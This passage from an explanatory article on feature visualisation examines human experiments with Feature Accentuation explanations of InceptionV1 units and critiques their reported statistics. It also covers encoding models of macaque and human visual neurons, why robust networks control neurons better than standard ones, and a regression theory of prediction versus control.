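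Accuracy varied much more between channels than between kinds of reference image. One channel that seemed to respond to yellow and black was easy, but participants did little better than chance on many others. The covered square also limits the test because it can hide a dog's eye and much of its face together. Participants in the *VITAL* user study also predicted the effect of covering part of an image, and they scored far higher with every kind of synthetic picture, so these percentages depend heavily on how researchers choose the trials.

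Neither experiment tested pictures that start from a given photograph. The test photographs in both were also among those that excite the unit most, so other top photographs are likely to explain them well. Accentuation is meant for less typical cases, where a unit responds strongly to a photograph that looks unlike the ones that usually excite it.

### Fifty units and three explanations

Hamblin and colleagues built their human experiment around such cases. They randomly selected 50 units in InceptionV1's mixed4e block and prepared one trial for each unit:

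1. They recorded the unit's activation at every position in the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs, about 2.45 million values by their count. The crop with the highest activation became the "dataset example".
2. Among the crops with the 1,000 highest activations, they chose the one whose mixed4e activations were least similar to those of the dataset example. This was the target, the image that needed explaining.
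3. For the wrong answer, they found the crop most similar to the target among those with zero activation for the unit.
4. For the right answer, they looked for crops about as similar to the target as the wrong answer was, and took the one that excited the unit most.

They measured similarity by the cosine between two lists of activations, which compares their proportions and ignores their overall magnitude. The two answers could differ by at most 0.05 on this measure, so general resemblance to the target was little help in choosing between them. Each crop in a trial came from a different photograph.

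One group of participants saw an accentuation of the target as the explanation, another saw the dataset example, and a control group saw no explanation. *Feature Accentuation* reports these results:

| Explanation | Participants | Mean accuracy | Published standard error | Units for which it was best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98 | 50.3% | 5.05 | 17 |
| Dataset example | 97 | 55.9% | 5.04 | 14 |
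| Accentuation | 98 | 58.4% | 4.98 | 22 |

The control group's score is reassuring because it means that the two answers alone did not reveal which was correct. In Zimmermann and colleagues' task, by contrast, people reached 60% without references.

The other results are harder to interpret. The paper reports 298 participants, but the groups add up to 293. It says accentuations led to better predictions on average across features (p = .021, two-sample t-test), but doesn't name the explanation it compared them with. If the published standard errors of about five points applied to the averages, neither the 2.5-point lead over dataset examples nor the 8.1-point lead over no explanation would be statistically significant.

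They probably don't. All three match the formula

√(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the accuracy and n is the size of the group. This is the standard error for n people who each answer one question. If everyone answered all 50 questions, as the design suggests, the uncertainty due to the choice of participants would be only about 0.7 points. A t-test that compared participants would then give the lead over dataset examples a p-value of roughly .01, not far from .021, and the lead over no explanation a much smaller one.

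But "across features" may mean that the test compared units instead, and then .021 could easily be the p-value for the comparison with the no-explanation condition. That would require accuracies to vary between units with a standard deviation of about 17 points, which is plausible given how much Zimmermann and colleagues' channels differed. With the same spread, the lead over dataset examples would have a p-value of about .5.

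The last column of the table is inconclusive. Its counts add up to 53 because of ties, so three equally good explanations would each be best for 17 or 18 units. A count of 22 is only slightly higher, and having no explanation was best for more units than having the dataset example.

The experiment therefore gives some evidence that accentuations help people with unusual images, but not that they help more than photographs do. Even if the small lead over dataset examples is real, it applies to targets that Hamblin and colleagues chose because they were unlike the dataset example. They also showed only one photograph, whereas Borowski and colleagues' results improved with more references. None of the groups saw a heatmap of the target, so we don't know how much an accentuation adds to marking the relevant region.

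An accuracy of 58% is low for a choice between two images. This is partly because the wrong answer was deliberately difficult, resembling the target in almost everything except the unit's response. People might do much better in practice if they saw accentuations of several photographs and used the masks that Hamblin and colleagues recommend, but nobody has published such a test.

### Turning a neuron into a direction

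A neuron in a monkey's brain has no gradient that a program could compute. To visualise what it responds to, researchers first build an encoding model, which predicts the neuron's response to an image from the activations of an artificial network. They show the animal many photographs, record the response to each, and fit a linear formula:

r̂(x) = w · f_l(x) + b

Here w holds one weight for each activation in layer l, and b is a constant. The network itself stays unchanged. A common way to find the weights is ridge regression, which minimises

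Σ_i (r_i − r̂(x_i))² + α‖w‖²

where r_i is the recorded response to photograph x_i. The second term discourages large weights, and α sets how strongly.

Apart from the constant, the formula for r̂ is the same as the one for a feature, with w as the direction v. Neuroscientists call this direction the encoding axis. Feature Accentuation can therefore treat the neuron like any other feature of the network and change a photograph so that the predicted response rises or falls.

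Prince, Park and colleagues (2024) first used this approach with brain scans of people. In a photograph with both a person and a scene, accentuation picked out the face for face-selective voxels and the surroundings for scene-selective voxels. The altered photographs also raised and lowered the responses a model predicted for another person's brain. But these were predictions, and a predicted response can rise without any change in the brain, just as a class score can rise because of an adversarial pattern.

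### Driving neurons in macaques

In *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested the predictions using electrode recordings from two macaques, in patches of the inferior temporal (IT) cortex that respond to faces. For each recording site, they fitted two encoding models to the responses to 800 photographs. One used a standard ResNet-50 and the other a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples. At many sites, the two models predicted responses to new photographs almost equally well.

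The researchers then selected the five most reliable sites and ten seed photographs. For each site and model, they made 11 accentuations of each photograph, which the model predicted would produce steadily increasing responses, from well below the response to the original photograph to well above it. This gave 110 images per site for each model. The monkey saw the images the next day, and the researchers measured how closely the recorded responses followed the intended order and spacing. They call this ability to adjust a response in steps "parametric control".

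| Average correlation between intended and recorded response | Robust ResNet-50 | Standard ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Monkey 1 | 0.855 | 0.470 |
| Monkey 2 | 0.711 | 0.308 |

The difference between the correlations is large. They would mean that the standard network's images changed the firing rate only about a third as much as the robust network's in both monkeys, if the intended levels had the same spread for both models, the responses were linear, and the noise was equal. The correlations alone can't establish this, because they don't measure whether a neuron reached the predicted rate. A series that produced a tenth of the intended change could still have a correlation near 1 if the recordings contained little noise.

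According to Prince and colleagues, the robust network's accentuations strengthened connected outlines, such as the curves of a face, while the standard network's mostly changed textures, such as fur. Both kinds of feature can help predict responses to ordinary photographs, where they often appear together, as in pictures of monkeys' faces. The accentuations separate the two, and these sites responded more reliably to the outlines.

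A further test used "controversial" images, for which one model predicted a high response and the other a low one. Wang (2025), in *Talk at VSS2025 Symposium Model-optimized stimuli*, reported that neurons responded more when the robust model predicted a high response and less when it predicted a low one. Both models predicted responses to photographs equally well, so Wang concludes that they share many useful features, but that the features only the robust model uses are closer to those of the neurons.

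These experiments were small and used carefully selected sites, and a comparison of two networks can't show that robust training is what matters in general. Wang (2025), in *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium*, describes later work with more animals and networks, using recordings from five macaques in V3, V4 and the front part of IT, and encoding models from ten networks, including AlexNet, ResNets and vision transformers. All the encoding models except AlexNet's had similar accuracy on new photographs. Adversarially trained ResNets and transformers consistently controlled neurons in the intended steps, and the correlation exceeded 0.8 at some sites.

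In August 2026, Prince, Wang, Fel and colleagues posted a preprint, *Parametric neural control differentiates top neural network models of primate visual cortex*. According to *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026), the preprint found that adversarially trained networks gave stronger control over neural activity than ordinary ones.

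In *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard*, McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025) used human brain scans but not accentuation. They fitted encoding models from 14 ordinary networks and several robust ResNet-50s to existing scans of areas that respond most strongly to faces, bodies or places. Then they changed photographs by plain gradient steps within a small distance of the original. For ordinary networks, imperceptible changes drastically altered the predictions, and changes made with one network usually had little effect on the predictions of another. The changes should have transferred if all these networks had found the same axis as the brain.

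McNeal and Ratan Murty also allowed larger changes, until each model's prediction had moved by about the same amount. With robust networks, targeting the face area made the photographs look either more or less like faces. Raising the predicted response of the place area turned people into parts of the background. These changes transferred better to other models, especially robust ones. Nobody has yet shown the altered photographs to people in a scanner, so this study supports the robust networks less directly than the macaque recordings do.

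### How a model can predict well and control badly

Two models can agree on ordinary photographs and still differ greatly on slightly altered ones. Wang, Prince and colleagues (2026) explain this with a simple linear model in *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control*. Prediction only requires the weights to give the right total for natural images, whereas control changes an image in the direction of the weights themselves.

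Let w be the true weights of a neuron and ŵ the fitted ones. If the features are uncorrelated and feature k varies across natural images with variance s_k, the expected squared error that the wrong weights cause is

Σ_k s_k (ŵ_k − w_k)²

A large error in a weight therefore hardly affects prediction if the weight's feature rarely varies, as is the case for many fine, high-frequency patterns in natural images.

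Suppose a neuron responds to a broad shape, whose variance is 1, but not to a fine texture, whose variance is 0.0001. The true weights are (1, 0), but the regression estimates them as (1, 3). The error adds 9 × 0.0001 = 0.0009 to the squared prediction error, which is less than a thousandth of the variance in the neuron's response, so the model looks nearly perfect when tested on new photographs.

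An image moved along the fitted weights gains three units of texture for every unit of shape. For each such step, the model predicts that the neuron's response will rise by 1 × 1 + 3 × 3 = 10, but the neuron does not respond to texture, so its response rises by only 1. Most of the visible change would also be in texture, so someone looking at the image would wrongly conclude that the neuron responds mainly to texture.

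The ridge penalty discourages such large weights, so real errors may be less extreme. But a hidden layer can have tens of thousands of activations, and 800 noisy responses cannot determine a separate weight for each. Wang and colleagues use random matrix theory to predict which weights will be least reliable, given the number of photographs, the number of features and the noise in the recordings.

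The explanation fits two other results from the group's larger study. Models that failed to control neurons tended to add high-frequency patterns, which had less effect on the neurons. Some of these models could still predict which images made with other models would be effective. In the example above, an image that gained two units of shape and no texture would raise both the predicted and the actual response by 2, so the model can evaluate this image correctly even though it can't produce an effective one itself.

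The theory starts from a list of features and leaves out the steps that carry a change back to the pixels. Olah and colleagues found that these steps can also add high-frequency patterns. Robust training may help with both problems, because a robust network's features react less to fine patterns. It would be useful to know how much changing the regression, but not the network, improves control. Wang's 2025 talk mentions fits with both ridge and lasso, which sets many weights to zero, but reports no difference in control between them.

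### Testing the model or testing the method

In the macaque experiments, the researchers compared networks but used the same visualisation method throughout. The results are good evidence that the robust encoding models matched the neurons' tuning more closely near the seed photographs, but can't show how much Feature Accentuation contributed. McNeal and Ratan Murty obtained face-like changes from robust networks with plain gradient steps, without frequency weights or random crops.

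The standard network's failures are also ambiguous. Its encoding axis may have been wrong. But if a model can identify effective images that the search can't produce, it contains information about the neuron that the search missed. A search that stayed closer to natural images might have controlled the neuron better with the same weights, and Wang and colleagues suggest developing accentuation in this direction.

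A test of the method would keep the encoding model the same and vary how the images are made. Plain ascent, PullbackAscent and Feature Accentuation could each produce a series from the same seed photographs, with the same predicted responses. A standard ResNet-50 would be the most informative network to use, since all three methods might work well with a robust one. A comparison with a diffusion-based method would also be worthwhile.

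A neuron's response to an accentuated image is also independent evidence that the altered features affect the neuron, because the neuron plays no part in the optimisation. A rise in a class score only confirms that the optimiser worked, since the score was its target. For an ordinary classifier, the nearest equivalent to the neural check is a test like Boreiko and colleagues' watermark experiment.

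A robust network can predict well how a neuron reacts to small changes in a photograph and still draw the boundaries between categories in different places than people do. Reznik and colleagues generated 1,008 images that pairs of robust classifiers confidently assigned to different classes, and asked 60 people to choose between the two classes. On images made to expose its disagreements with the others, each of the four classifiers matched individual people's answers only 49% to 51% of the time, while the majority choice of the other participants matched them 85% to 87% of the time. Seventeen other robust classifiers, which were not used to make the images, agreed with individual people 67% of the time on average, compared with 81% for two people.

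Neural control also cannot show whether a viewer has correctly identified the relevant feature. An accentuation that strengthens a face's outline may also change the eyes, contrast and background, and the electrode records only the response to the whole image. The researchers' descriptions of outlines and fur come from looking at the pictures. One could check them by changing the outline and the fur separately and recording the same neuron's response to each change.
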